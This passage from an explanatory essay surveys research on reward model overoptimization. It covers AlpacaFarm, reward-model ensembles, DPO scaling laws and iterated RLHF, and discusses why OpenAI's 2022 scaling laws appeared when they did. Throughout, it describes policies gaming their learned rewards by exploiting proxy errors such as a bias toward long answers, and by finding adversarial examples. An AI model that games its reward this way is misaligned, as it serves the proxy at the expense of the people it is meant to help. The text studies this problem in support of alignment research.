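Randomly flipping 25% of the labels turns a 60% preference into 55% and a unanimous one into 75%. This halves the preferred answer's lead over 50%, so detecting it takes about four times as many labels when preferences are nearly even, and more when they are stronger. Label noise therefore acts much like a reduction in training data, which Gao and colleagues had found to increase overoptimization.

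The gold model's labels in 2022 had no noise, because the answer with the higher gold score always won. A proxy trained on the same number of human comparisons, which are noisier, would probably reach its peak earlier than the 2022 curves suggest. Overoptimization doesn't require noise, since the gold scores in 2022 fell without it. However, the 2022 proxies had at most 3 billion parameters, while those in AlpacaFarm started from the 7-billion-parameter policy. A larger reward model's errors may show only with noisier labels or more optimization.

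Human labels cost $300 per 1,000 comparisons. The noisy simulator cost $6, making it 50 times cheaper, although the paper's introduction gives the ratio as 45. The evaluation version, which has no random flips, cost $12. Having people judge one policy on the 805 test instructions cost $242, so a 20-point curve would cost about $4,800 with human judges and $190 with simulated ones.

The evaluation simulator ranked the trained policies and several existing models in almost the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 without the existing models. But a simulator that reproduces human inconsistency is a poor source of training labels. When people judged the final policies, PPO with labels from the noisy pool had a win rate of 43%, slightly below the starting policy's 44%. PPO's win rate was 50% with labels from the single GPT-4 prompt and 55% with human labels.

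### The gold-model experiment with open models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-model design using AlpacaFarm's instructions. Their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model that Dubois's team had trained on human preferences. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Each proxy was trained for five passes over comparisons for 46,000 prompts, usually with 25% of the labels flipped.

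The gold scores showed the same broad trends as in 2022, rising and then falling, and improving with larger proxies and more comparisons. The proxies were built from Pythia models and the gold model from a LLaMA model, which belongs to a different pretrained family. This partly addresses the worry that the 2022 results depended on the proxies and the gold model sharing an architecture and pretraining, although all these models learned from broadly similar text.

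With noise-free labels, Coste and colleagues found it difficult to observe overoptimization under best-of-n. Compute limited them to an n of 12,500, or 8.4 nats, which took about 700 GPU-hours for 1,000 prompts. Gao and colleagues had gone to 60,000, or 10 nats. This result doesn't contradict the 2022 law, because the gold reward could peak beyond 8.4 nats.

The replication compared trends by eye and did not report values of α and β. Its PPO curves would also be hard to compare numerically with those from 2022, because it estimated the KL divergence as the average of half the squared log probability ratio. This estimate is never negative and varies less between samples than the usual one, but it is accurate only if the new policy is close to the old one. For example, if every sampled answer has a log ratio of 10, the true divergence is 10 nats, but this formula gives 50.

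*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports the same rise and fall under PPO with OPT, another family of open models from Meta. The policy and proxy each had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6.7 billion.

### Ensembles of reward models

A reward model may overrate an answer because of an accident of training, such as the order of the comparisons. A second reward model, trained on the same data in a different order, may not repeat the mistake. Coste and colleagues therefore trained five proxies that differed only in their random seeds and tried three ways of combining their scores:

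- **Mean.** The policy receives the average score.
- **Worst case.** The policy receives the lowest score.
- **Uncertainty-weighted.** The policy receives the average minus λ times the variance of the five scores, where λ sets the size of the penalty for disagreement.

Suppose the proxies score one answer 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and another 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 4.3. The second answer has the higher mean, 1.5 against 1.0, because one proxy overrates it. The worst-case rule ranks the first answer higher, 0.9 to 0.7. The uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 0.5 does too, by about 1.0 to 0.5.

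Under best-of-n, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no overoptimization within the tested range, but the mean still overoptimized when labels were noisy. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single proxy by about 30% without noise and about 75% with it, though the largest gain in the abstract is 70%. These percentages depend on where the gold score's zero lies, so win rates are easier to interpret. The table shows how often the uncertainty-weighted ensemble's answer had a higher gold score than a single proxy's, using noisy labels.

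| Parameters in each proxy | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 61% | 59% |
| 44 million | 58% | 63% |
| 1.3 billion | 74% | 63% |

The ensembles still helped at the largest size, where each proxy was nearly as large as the policy. Enlarging a reward model and combining several therefore seem to be separate ways to improve the result.

Under PPO, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2, which considerably lowered its final performance. With ensembles and the small penalty, the gold score stayed close to its best value even when training continued for 10,000 steps.

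These results suggest that part of the fall with a single proxy comes from errors specific to one training run. An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members learned from the data. For example, if annotators consistently overrate long answers, all five proxies can score those answers too highly. Running five reward models also takes more compute than running one. *Scalable Ensembling* reduces the compute by using a single model with three output layers that each produce a score, and reports gold scores similar to those from three separate models.

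### Validation loss as a warning sign

In 2022, Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation losses are equally robust. Among the five 44-million-parameter proxies in the noise-free best-of-n runs by Coste and colleagues, the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. The differences in loss were small, so this doesn't rule out a relationship across very different sizes or datasets. But proxies with the same size and training data can behave differently under optimization, and validation loss did not predict which ones would overoptimize. Most of the 2022 points in this comparison were averages over several seeds, which would hide such differences. A law fitted to averages may therefore predict the typical run better than it predicts a run with a particular reward model.

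### Preferences without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, trains a policy on comparisons without first training a reward model. It relies on the earlier result that the best policy under a KL penalty gives each answer y a probability proportional to π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/τ). Here τ is the strength of the penalty, written this way to distinguish it from the β in the 2022 laws. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

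r(y) = τ · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + constant

The constant is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it disappears when we subtract one score from another. If a person prefers answer B to answer A, the logistic loss becomes

−ln σ( τ · ln( π(B) / π₀(B) ) − τ · ln( π(A) / π₀(A) ) )

where σ is the logistic function. The loss now depends only on the policy, so training the policy also trains an implicit reward model.

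A smaller τ lets the policy move further. For the implicit reward model to predict a 73% preference for B, its scores must differ by 1. The two log ratios must then differ by 2 if τ = 0.5, and by 20 if τ = 0.05.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. IPO aims for a fixed gap between the implicit scores instead of always rewarding a larger one, and SLiC stops widening the gap once it is large enough. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons from OpenAI's summarization project, using seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with the reference summaries for 256 posts.

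As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell under all three methods. With weak penalties, most policies performed best after about a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. This decline began before any comparison was repeated, so repetition can't explain it. IPO was less prone to overoptimization than the other two methods, and its largest model showed little or none. The trends were similar with Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons.

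The 1-billion-parameter model moved further from its starting point and began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was more robust. This matches the direction of the 2022 trend with reward-model size. But each model is both the policy and the implicit reward model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of policy size from that of reward-model size.

These policies overoptimize even though training never uses a reward model to score new answers. Rafailov and colleagues explain this with a prompt that has three possible answers. Suppose A and B are equally likely at first, one person prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, and nobody compares C with anything. The loss is lowest when A and B remain equally likely, but it doesn't constrain the probability of C. A policy that gives A and B 49% each and C 2% has the same loss as one that gives A and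 B 1% each and C 98%.

The researchers also trained a small network on a single comparison between two paths in an artificial decision tree. All three methods moved substantial probability to paths outside that comparison. A language model has far more possible answers than training comparisons, so its data likewise leaves most of its behavior undetermined.

Answer length was one feature the policies exploited. Length alone explained more of the variation in the implicit reward in the smaller models than in the larger ones. Adding a length penalty changed the curve but did not prevent overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

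The implicit reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons did not predict the policy's win rate either. With IPO, the two had a weak positive relationship across model sizes, because larger models did better on both, but no relationship among models of the same size. This agrees with the evidence from the five proxies that ordinary validation measures poorly predict behavior under optimization.

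### How well do the formulas fit?

Dubois's team plotted win rates against reward-model scores, not KL divergence, so their curves don't test either 2022 formula. Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement learning law, d(α − β ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, using GPT-4 win rates in place of gold scores. The law's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but about the same as that of a quadratic in d, which is the general form of the best-of-n law. These results therefore support using d as the horizontal axis but don't favor one law over the other.

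The formulas are hard to tell apart over a limited range. With the invented coefficients used earlier (α = 0.45, β = 0.15), the reinforcement learning law peaks at 1.11. A quadratic that matches the law at d = 1, 5 and 10 stays within 0.05 of it between those points. At d = 20, however, the law gives a score of about 0 and the quadratic about −1.4, so a clear test would need measurements far beyond the peak. With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% also has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is enough to hide small differences in shape.

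Both 2022 formulas eventually fall without limit, but a win rate can't fall below 0%, so the fit can hold only over part of the range. The fit is evidence that the formula describes the measured curve well, but not that its coefficients mean the same thing as in 2022.

The formula that Aouad and colleagues found in 2026 gives only the height of the peak for best-of-n, so it does not test the shape of the curve on either side.

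In the later experiments with open models, larger reward models also usually do better. But these experiments compare only two or three sizes and don't estimate β for each, so they can't confirm that β falls by about the same amount with every tenfold increase in parameters.

### More rounds of labels

For repeated labeling, the 2022 laws predict that splitting a reinforcement learning run of total distance d into k equal rounds adds βd ln k to the gold score, as derived in the previous section. This prediction assumes that the coefficients stay constant between rounds and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues asked for tests of both assumptions.

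The formula also predicts how the peak moves. Its slope is zero at

d = k · exp(α/β − 1)

which is k times the distance of the peak in a single run. The height of the peak is still βd, so it is also k times as great. This is what k identical rounds would produce if each started from the previous policy and stopped at its own peak. The table uses the same invented coefficients.

| Rounds | Score at d = 7.39 | Gain from the extra round | Highest possible score | KL at the highest score (nats) |
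|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | – | 1.11 | 55 |
| 2 | 1.88 | 0.77 | 2.22 | 218 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 0.45 | 3.33 | 491 |
| 4 | 2.65 | 0.32 | 4.43 | 874 |

Each extra round adds less than the one before if the total distance is fixed, but the formula predicts no such slowdown if the policy can move further with every round.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy and the same 7-billion-parameter gold model Coste's team used. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labeled them, and the researchers trained a new proxy. They then ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a very small KL penalty. Most proxies had 70 million parameters, and some had 160 million. They ran nearly every design with eight random seeds.

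Repeated labeling helped when each round restarted from the original policy. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high divergences. The gap between proxy and gold scores also narrowed with each round, though some overoptimization remained.

Training each proxy on all the comparisons collected so far gave the best results, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. However, by the fourth round this proxy had four times as much data as the first. Proxies trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first-round proxy, even though the amount of data and the starting policy were the same. Their improvement must therefore come from the answers in the data, which an already optimized policy had written. This supports the view that overoptimization arises partly because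 a policy moves away from the answers its reward model was trained on.

These proxies also learned from fewer than the roughly 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues had found necessary. Training made five passes through the data, but extra passes had made little difference in the 2022 experiment. This result, like the smooth data curve found in 2026, suggests that the threshold was specific to the 2022 setup.

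For most designs, the gains became small after three rounds. This alone doesn't contradict the formula, which also predicts shrinking gains at a fixed distance. But restarting from the original policy breaks the formula's assumption that each round continues from the last. Each round repeats the whole distance with a better proxy instead of covering part of it, so any improvement must come from a change in the coefficients, which the formula treats as constant.

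Wolf and colleagues also tested a design closer to the one in the formula, in which each round continues from the previous policy. This design performed worst. The policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth.

This is still not a clean refutation, because every round ran for a fixed number of steps instead of stopping near its peak. With the invented coefficients, the formula also predicts that a round longer than d = 20 lowers the gold score, and that four such rounds lower it four times as much. The researchers also observed that prolonged optimization made the policy's answers less varied, which left later rounds with less to improve, and the formula omits this effect.

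As a compromise, the researchers started some rounds by mixing the latest policy's weights with the weights that policy had started from. Policies trained this way improved steadily on average, but runs that had overoptimized badly did not recover. The evidence therefore supports the prediction that fresh labels reduce overoptimization, but not the specific gain of βd ln k. Testing that amount would require starting each round from the previous round's policy, stopping each round early, and fitting α and β separately for each.

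Some of the remaining error may also not show up in average scores. Wolf and colleagues put the proxy and gold scores on a common scale and compared their distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are the same. In every round, the discrepancy fell at first but rose again at high divergences. A value of zero would not prove that the two models agreed, since they could produce the same distribution of scores while scoring individual answers differently.

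More rounds may never remove the problem. A reward model is stable if retraining it on answers from the policy it produced gives the same reward model. A known theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges to a stable reward model under certain conditions, one of which is that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's answers. The researchers point out that PPO doesn't generally meet this condition, because a slight change in rewards can lead to a very different policy.

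In these experiments too, larger reward models did better, with the 160-million-parameter proxies consistently leading to higher gold scores than the 70-million-parameter ones. The difference was largest when the researchers combined proxies from different rounds by averaging their scores or taking the lowest. By the fourth round, these combinations did nearly as well as a single proxy trained on all the data.

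## Why the measurement came in 2022

Most tests after 2022 used small open models and automatic labels, so OpenAI's experiment may not have needed all the resources it used. The table compares the experiment with the earlier cases and one replication.

| Case | True reward | Proxy | Optimizer | Unit of pressure | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibarz and colleagues, 2018 | Game score | Small image network, frozen | Reinforcement learning | Training steps | Game | Game score collapsed in 3 of 9 games while the proxy score rose |
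| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Human judges | 1.3B reward model | Reinforcement learning | KL divergence | KL penalty | Preference rose, then fell |
| Same project, 2020 | Human judges | ROUGE and three reward models | Best-of-n | n | Proxy | Preference peaked earliest and lowest with ROUGE |
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021 | Formula | Formula that omits attributes | Iterative optimization | Iterations | Attributes in the proxy | Utility rose, then fell |
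| WebGPT, 2021 | Human judges and a held-out reward model | Reward model | Best-of-n | n | n, up to 64 | No fall |
| Pan and colleagues, 2022 | Formula | Formula with a flaw | Reinforcement learning | Network size, training steps and others | Mainly policy size | True reward fell with 5 of 9 proxies |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Held-out reward models and crowdworkers | Reward models, 13M to 52B | Reinforcement learning | Training samples, √KL | Policy and reward-model size | Proxy and held-out scores diverged |
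| Gao and colleagues, 2022 | 6B gold model | Reward models, 3M to 3B | Best-of-n and reinforcement learning | √KL | Reward-model size, data, policy size, KL penalty | One formula per method, with β falling as reward models grow |
| Coste and colleagues, 2023 | 7B gold model | Reward models, 7M to 1.3B | Best-of-n and reinforcement learning | KL divergence | Reward-model size, data, label noise, ensembles | Same broad trends, no fitted coefficients |

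Gao and colleagues attribute the delay to the cost of human preference data. They say the measurement takes many labels because the effects are small and fitting a scaling law requires many measurements. Another possible reason is that the experiment needed large reward models, since its gold model had 6 billion parameters.

Whether these explanations hold depends on what counts as the measurement. It could mean showing that the true reward rises and then falls, plotting it in a unit that several optimization methods share, or fitting a law across reward-model sizes, and these have very different requirements.

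### Showing a rise and a fall

Researchers could show the effect without large reward models or cheap labels. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example takes a few lines of code, and the Atari reward models had at most a few hundred thousand weights. In summarization, the proxy can even be a fixed formula such as ROUGE. Stiennon and colleagues cite a 2017 observation by Paulus, Xiong and Socher that optimizing ROUGE does not consistently improve summaries, and a 2019 robotics project in which learned rewards failed in a similar way.

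Human judges can detect a large fall with few comparisons. Suppose labelers prefer a policy's answers 60% of the time at the peak and 30% of the time after heavy optimization. With 100 comparisons at each level, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so a 30-point fall is easy to detect. Testing ten levels would take 1,000 comparisons, about 1.5% of the number in the 2020 summarization dataset.

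Large reward models make the effect harder to show, because the true reward peaks later when the proxy is better.

### Plotting it in a common unit

By 2020, Stiennon and colleagues had most of what a shared axis requires. They had measured the KL divergence of their reinforcement learning policies and given the formula that converts the n in best-of-n sampling into a KL divergence. They could have plotted both methods on one chart, although their best-of-n runs would have covered less than 7 nats of a 250-nat axis.

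The formula for n follows from the ranks of the answers, so it works with a reward model of any size. For reinforcement learning, the policy has to assign a probability to each output, which every language model does.

In Atari, the choice of training method made this harder. Ibarz and colleagues used deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the value of each action. The policy takes the action with the highest estimate, except on a small share ε of steps, when it acts at random. If two such policies favor different actions on the same screen, and there are 18 possible actions, they diverge by 7.4 nats at that step when ε is 0.01 but by only 4.6 nats when ε is 0.1. The total divergence is therefore mostly the number of disagreements multiplied by a number that depends on ε. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had used a policy-gradient method, which learns action probabilities directly,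 so they could have calculated a more meaningful divergence.

Best-of-n sampling would have avoided the problem. A researcher could have let a policy play 1,000 episodes, scored each one with a frozen reward model and read the true score from the game. Expert demonstrations in Beamrider, one of the nine games, averaged about 9,700 steps per episode, so 1,000 episodes of that length would take about 10 million steps, a fifth of one training run in the 2018 project.

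Such a curve could have been plotted in 2018 without large models or paid labels, but it would have reached only about 6 nats. The scores in the frozen runs may not have collapsed until much further out, so the curve might not have shown a fall.

### The number of labels a law requires

Fitting a law across reward-model sizes takes far more data. If the preference rate is near 50%, a standard error of one percentage point requires 2,500 comparisons:

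√(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,500) = 0.01

As an illustration, take 8 reward models, 2 optimization methods and 10 levels of optimization. This gives 160 points, and

8 × 2 × 10 × 2,500 = 400,000 comparisons

This is about six times the 64,832 comparisons in the 2020 summarization dataset, and it covers only the evaluation. The 2022 experiment used another 90,000 comparisons to train the proxies, and its tests of dataset size, policy size and the KL penalty would add more points.

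Fitting a law requires this precision because its coefficients are sensitive to noise. Suppose a researcher measures how often people prefer the optimized policy to the initial one, converts these rates into score gaps with the logistic formula, and fits the best-of-n law d(α − βd) to ten points spread evenly up to d = 3.2. If α is 0.8 and β is 0.16, the standard error of β is about 0.011 with 2,500 comparisons per point and about 0.035 with 250. If a larger reward model lowered β to 0.13, the change would be borderline detectable with 2,500 comparisons per point and undetectable with 250. A trend across all eight reward models would be easier to detect than a change between two of them, so a rough version of the law could be fitted with fewer labels.

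The time needed to collect 400,000 comparisons depends heavily on the task. At the 750 labels an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assumed for short game clips, one person would need about 530 hours. Long answers with citations take much longer to judge. John Schulman, who helped build WebGPT, said in a 2022 interview on the reinforcement learning podcast TalkRL that its labelers might spend half an hour on a comparison, from which the researchers used only one bit of information. At that pace, 400,000 comparisons would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 people working full time for a year.

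Labels for ordinary instructions cost less. At the $300 per 1,000 comparisons that Dubois and colleagues paid in 2023, the grid would cost $120,000, which would be a serious obstacle for a university group but probably not for OpenAI. The expense of human labels therefore explains the delay better for difficult tasks than for simple ones.

The efficient best-of-n estimator is also impractical with human judges, because it needs a true score for every sample, including those that are never selected. Coste and colleagues generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, or 12.5 million in all, which is more than 190 times the number of comparisons in the 2020 dataset. Generating the answers and scoring them with both reward models took about 700 GPU-hours. Stiennon and colleagues used about 7,700 GPU-hours (320 GPU-days) to train one 6.7-billion-parameter policy, though possibly on different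 hardware.

Researchers could have human judges compare only the winning answers, but each comparison would need a new set of n answers. At n = 60,000, the 2,500 comparisons for a single point would require generating 150 million answers.

A law as precise and far-reaching as the one from 2022 therefore nearly required automatic labels. A game score or any other fixed function could have supplied them instead of a large model, as long as it was hard enough for the proxy to learn.

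### Why the range of sizes mattered

When the true reward is itself a learned model, called the gold model, there is good reason to make it larger than its proxies. Coste and colleagues explain that the difference in size simulates real training, in which human preferences are too complex for a network of finite capacity to capture. If the proxy had the same size and architecture as the gold model, it could come close to copying it, given enough data, and this would reduce overoptimization in a way that wouldn't happen with human preferences.

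The gold model's size therefore limits the range of proxies that researchers can compare. Near that limit, a falling β might show only that the proxies had become similar to the gold model. The largest proxy in 2022 was half the size of its gold model. Later experiments by Coste's team and in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* both used gold models about five times as large as the largest proxy.

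The measurement also requires reward models above a minimum size. Gao and colleagues trained two with fewer than 3 million parameters, but their accuracy was close to chance. Optimizing against such a model is little better than choosing at random, so its curve would hardly rise to begin with. The minimum depends on the task, since Atari reward models worked with at most a tenth as many parameters.

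For text, the usable proxy sizes thus run from about 3 million parameters to somewhere below the size of the gold model. A 6-billion-parameter gold model allowed a thousandfold range, with the largest proxy at 3 billion parameters, half the gold model's size. If researchers in 2019 had built a gold model from the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that Ziegler's team used for summarization, the same margin would have allowed proxies from 3 million to 387 million parameters, a range of about 130-fold. That is enough to look for a trend, and a bigger gold model mainly extends the law to larger proxies.

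Researchers also need pretrained language models across the range of sizes, preferably trained in the same way so that only size differs. Coste's team notes that a larger reward model requires substantial pretraining, which can be very costly. OpenAI had the GPT-3 series, and Coste's team used Pythia, an open collection of language models released in 2023. Before such collections existed, outside groups would have found it harder to repeat the 2022 design, even with free labels.

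Measuring overoptimization requires a proxy that makes mistakes a policy can find. For text, a large gold model is a convenient way to ensure this, but the true reward doesn't have to come from a larger network. An Atari score comes from a simple program, and the reward models still had exploitable errors because they had learned from only a few thousand pairs of clips.

### What researchers already had by 2020

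The strongest evidence against the supposed preconditions is that OpenAI had met them two years earlier.

| Ingredient | First used in the cases above |
|---|---|
| Free labels from a known true reward | 2017, robotics and Atari |
| A learned model as the true reward | 2019, sentiment of book passages |
| KL divergence as a measure of optimization | 2019–2020, OpenAI's language-model projects |
| Formula for the divergence of best-of-n | 2020, summarization |
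| Reward models with up to 13 billion parameters | 2020, summarization |
| Efficient estimator for best-of-n | 2021, WebGPT |
| Reward roughly linear in √KL | 2022, Anthropic's assistant |

Stiennon and colleagues had seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. They could have treated the largest as the gold model, relabeled their comparisons with it, retrained the other six on the new labels and optimized a policy against each. This would have covered at most an eightyfold range of model sizes, but it would have been recognizably the 2022 experiment. They also knew the idea of a learned judge, because six of them had worked on the 2019 sentiment experiment.

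Researchers could have made the measurement even earlier on Atari games by training reward networks of several sizes on synthetic labels, freezing them, and recording the game score as new policies optimized against them. Ibarz and colleagues already valued synthetic labels for making it possible to run many simulations. They varied the number of labels and the use of demonstrations, but not the size of the reward network.

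The 2023 replication by Coste and colleagues adds some support. They saw the same broad trends with three sizes of proxy, all of which would have been feasible in 2020, but their gold model had 7 billion parameters and they fitted no coefficients. Their results show that small proxies are enough to reproduce the pattern, but not whether three sizes would have been enough to discover the logarithmic trend in β.

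If the ingredients were available by 2020, the cost of labels explains why nobody fitted the law with human judges, but not why another two years passed before anyone fitted it with a gold model.

### Scaling laws as a method

Perhaps researchers first needed the idea of looking for such a law. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues made this approach prominent in January 2020 with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that a language model's loss in predicting text follows a power law in model size, dataset size and training compute. Under a power law, each tenfold increase multiplies the loss by the same factor. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, while details such as the network's width or depth made little difference within a wide range.

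Researchers find a scaling law by training many models that differ in one quantity, fitting a simple formula to the results and using it to predict how untrained models will perform. Kaplan and colleagues used their formulas to decide how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training. A formula for overoptimization could similarly help developers decide how far to optimize against a reward model.

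The 2020 study clearly influenced the 2022 paper. Gao and colleagues describe their results as scaling laws, cite the 2020 study for successfully predicting the properties of language models, and thank Jared Kaplan for discussion and feedback. They adopted its method but not its power-law formula, because α and β follow approximately logarithmic trends.

In 2018, a researcher who saw a reward model fail had no prominent example to suggest that the failure would change smoothly with network size. This could explain why nobody fitted a law before 2020.

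This explanation is weaker for the next two years, because the same company had both the method and the reward models. Dario Amodei and Jeffrey Wu co-wrote both Kaplan's paper and the 2020 summarization paper. The summarization team measured how reward models' accuracy on ordinary summaries improves with model size, but did not apply the method to their behavior under optimization.

### The measuring tools

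The estimator and the square-root axis appeared shortly before the 2022 experiment, so it looks as if the measurement had to wait for them. OpenAI's April 2022 post explained both the estimator and the divergence formula, and recommended best-of-n as "well-suited to empirical studies of Goodhart’s law and related phenomena". The scaling-laws paper followed six months later.

However, neither tool depended on a recent technical advance. The estimator uses simple counting, and researchers could have drawn new answers each time instead. They could also have plotted the reward against the divergence itself, though using the square root made a simple formula easier to find.

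The tools may have arrived late because few people needed them. The estimator saves work only for researchers who want true scores at many values of n and can get those scores cheaply. Its development and the use of automatic judges therefore encouraged each other. The tools' late arrival probably delayed the measurement by months rather than years.

### What the researchers were trying to do

The earlier projects had other aims. Ibarz and colleagues wanted a policy that could play Atari without access to the score. They found that policies exploited frozen reward models, but that continuing to collect new labels during training prevented persistent exploitation. They took this as evidence that their method was effective. To measure how a frozen reward model fails, they would have had to study a setup they advised against.

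Stiennon and colleagues came closer to the later question. They wrote that it was unclear how much one could optimize against a reward model before its evaluations became useless, and they ran their sweep of KL penalties to find out. But their main goal was to produce better summaries, and they had too few labels to include a comparison with supervised models trained on an equivalent amount of high-quality human demonstrations. A larger study of overoptimization would have competed for the same labelers, unless they had thought of using a reward model as the judge instead of people.

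Schulman's interview with TalkRL suggests a broader change in priorities. He had spent years on reinforcement learning algorithms and moved to human feedback after seeing what GPT-3 could do. In benchmarks, he said, researchers usually write the reward function themselves, but in real uses people have to judge whether the system did well. While most of the field worked on benchmarks, researchers could avoid a flawed learned reward by using the true one. Flawed rewards became a practical problem once companies began using learned rewards to train language models for the public.

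By the time of the interview, Schulman regarded overoptimization as one of the tricky parts of the method. He said that a policy will exploit the errors in its reward model and eventually find adversarial examples, inputs that cause the reward model to make a mistake. He considered this worse than ordinary unfamiliar data because the optimization targets the errors. He worried less about random noise in human labels than about consistent biases, such as a preference for long answers. The 2022 experiment left out those biases because a gold model can't reveal them.

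This account fits the timing better than a lack of resources does, but the evidence is indirect. Schulman was explaining why he moved to human feedback, not why the team ran this experiment, and he is only one of the paper's three authors. Published papers also rarely record which experiments a team considered and rejected, or whether someone had tried a gold model earlier without success.

### What the taxonomy contributed

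Goodhart's law was clearly part of the motivation. Gao and colleagues begin their paper with it and hope measurements will help others develop theoretical models of the law for neural networks. In announcing the results, leogao invited people interested in both alignment theory and experiments to apply for jobs at OpenAI, and listed Goodhart's law among the topics the team wanted to study with large language models.

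The four kinds of failure are much less prominent. They first appear in the discussion, after the results, where the paper introduces Manheim and Garrabrant's classification as "one useful taxonomy". OpenAI's April post had explained how to measure the effects of Goodhart's law without using the four kinds. In his summary, leogao describes the links between the formulas and the taxonomy as "initial correspondences".

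The taxonomy also had little influence on the experiment's design. The researchers varied reward-model size, data, policy size, the optimization method and the KL penalty, none of which corresponds to a single kind of failure. They chose the two formulas by trying different ones on the data. Someone could have run the same experiments and fitted the same curves without having read Garrabrant's post.

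An experiment based on the taxonomy would probably have used a separate proxy for each kind of failure. To study regressional failure, for instance, researchers could add random noise of a known size to the gold scores and check the result against the formula for normal variables. To study causal failure, they could build a proxy that rewards length in a setting where length and quality share a cause. Each curve would then show the effect of a single known defect. In the 2022 experiment, the proxies' errors came from ordinary training, which was more realistic but left several kinds of failure mixed together.

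The taxonomy did shape the analysis, providing the terms for the proof about small, independent noise, the separate readings of α and β, and the prediction about repeated labeling. The clearest case of the taxonomy suggesting an experiment is a study of adversarial Goodhart, which the researchers left to future work. They thought adversarial Goodhart might break the trends in the paper.

On this evidence, the taxonomy served mainly as a vocabulary for interpreting the results. But Gao and colleagues don't describe how the project began, and they could have had the four kinds in mind from the start and still placed them in the discussion. Drafts or recollections from the three authors could settle the question.
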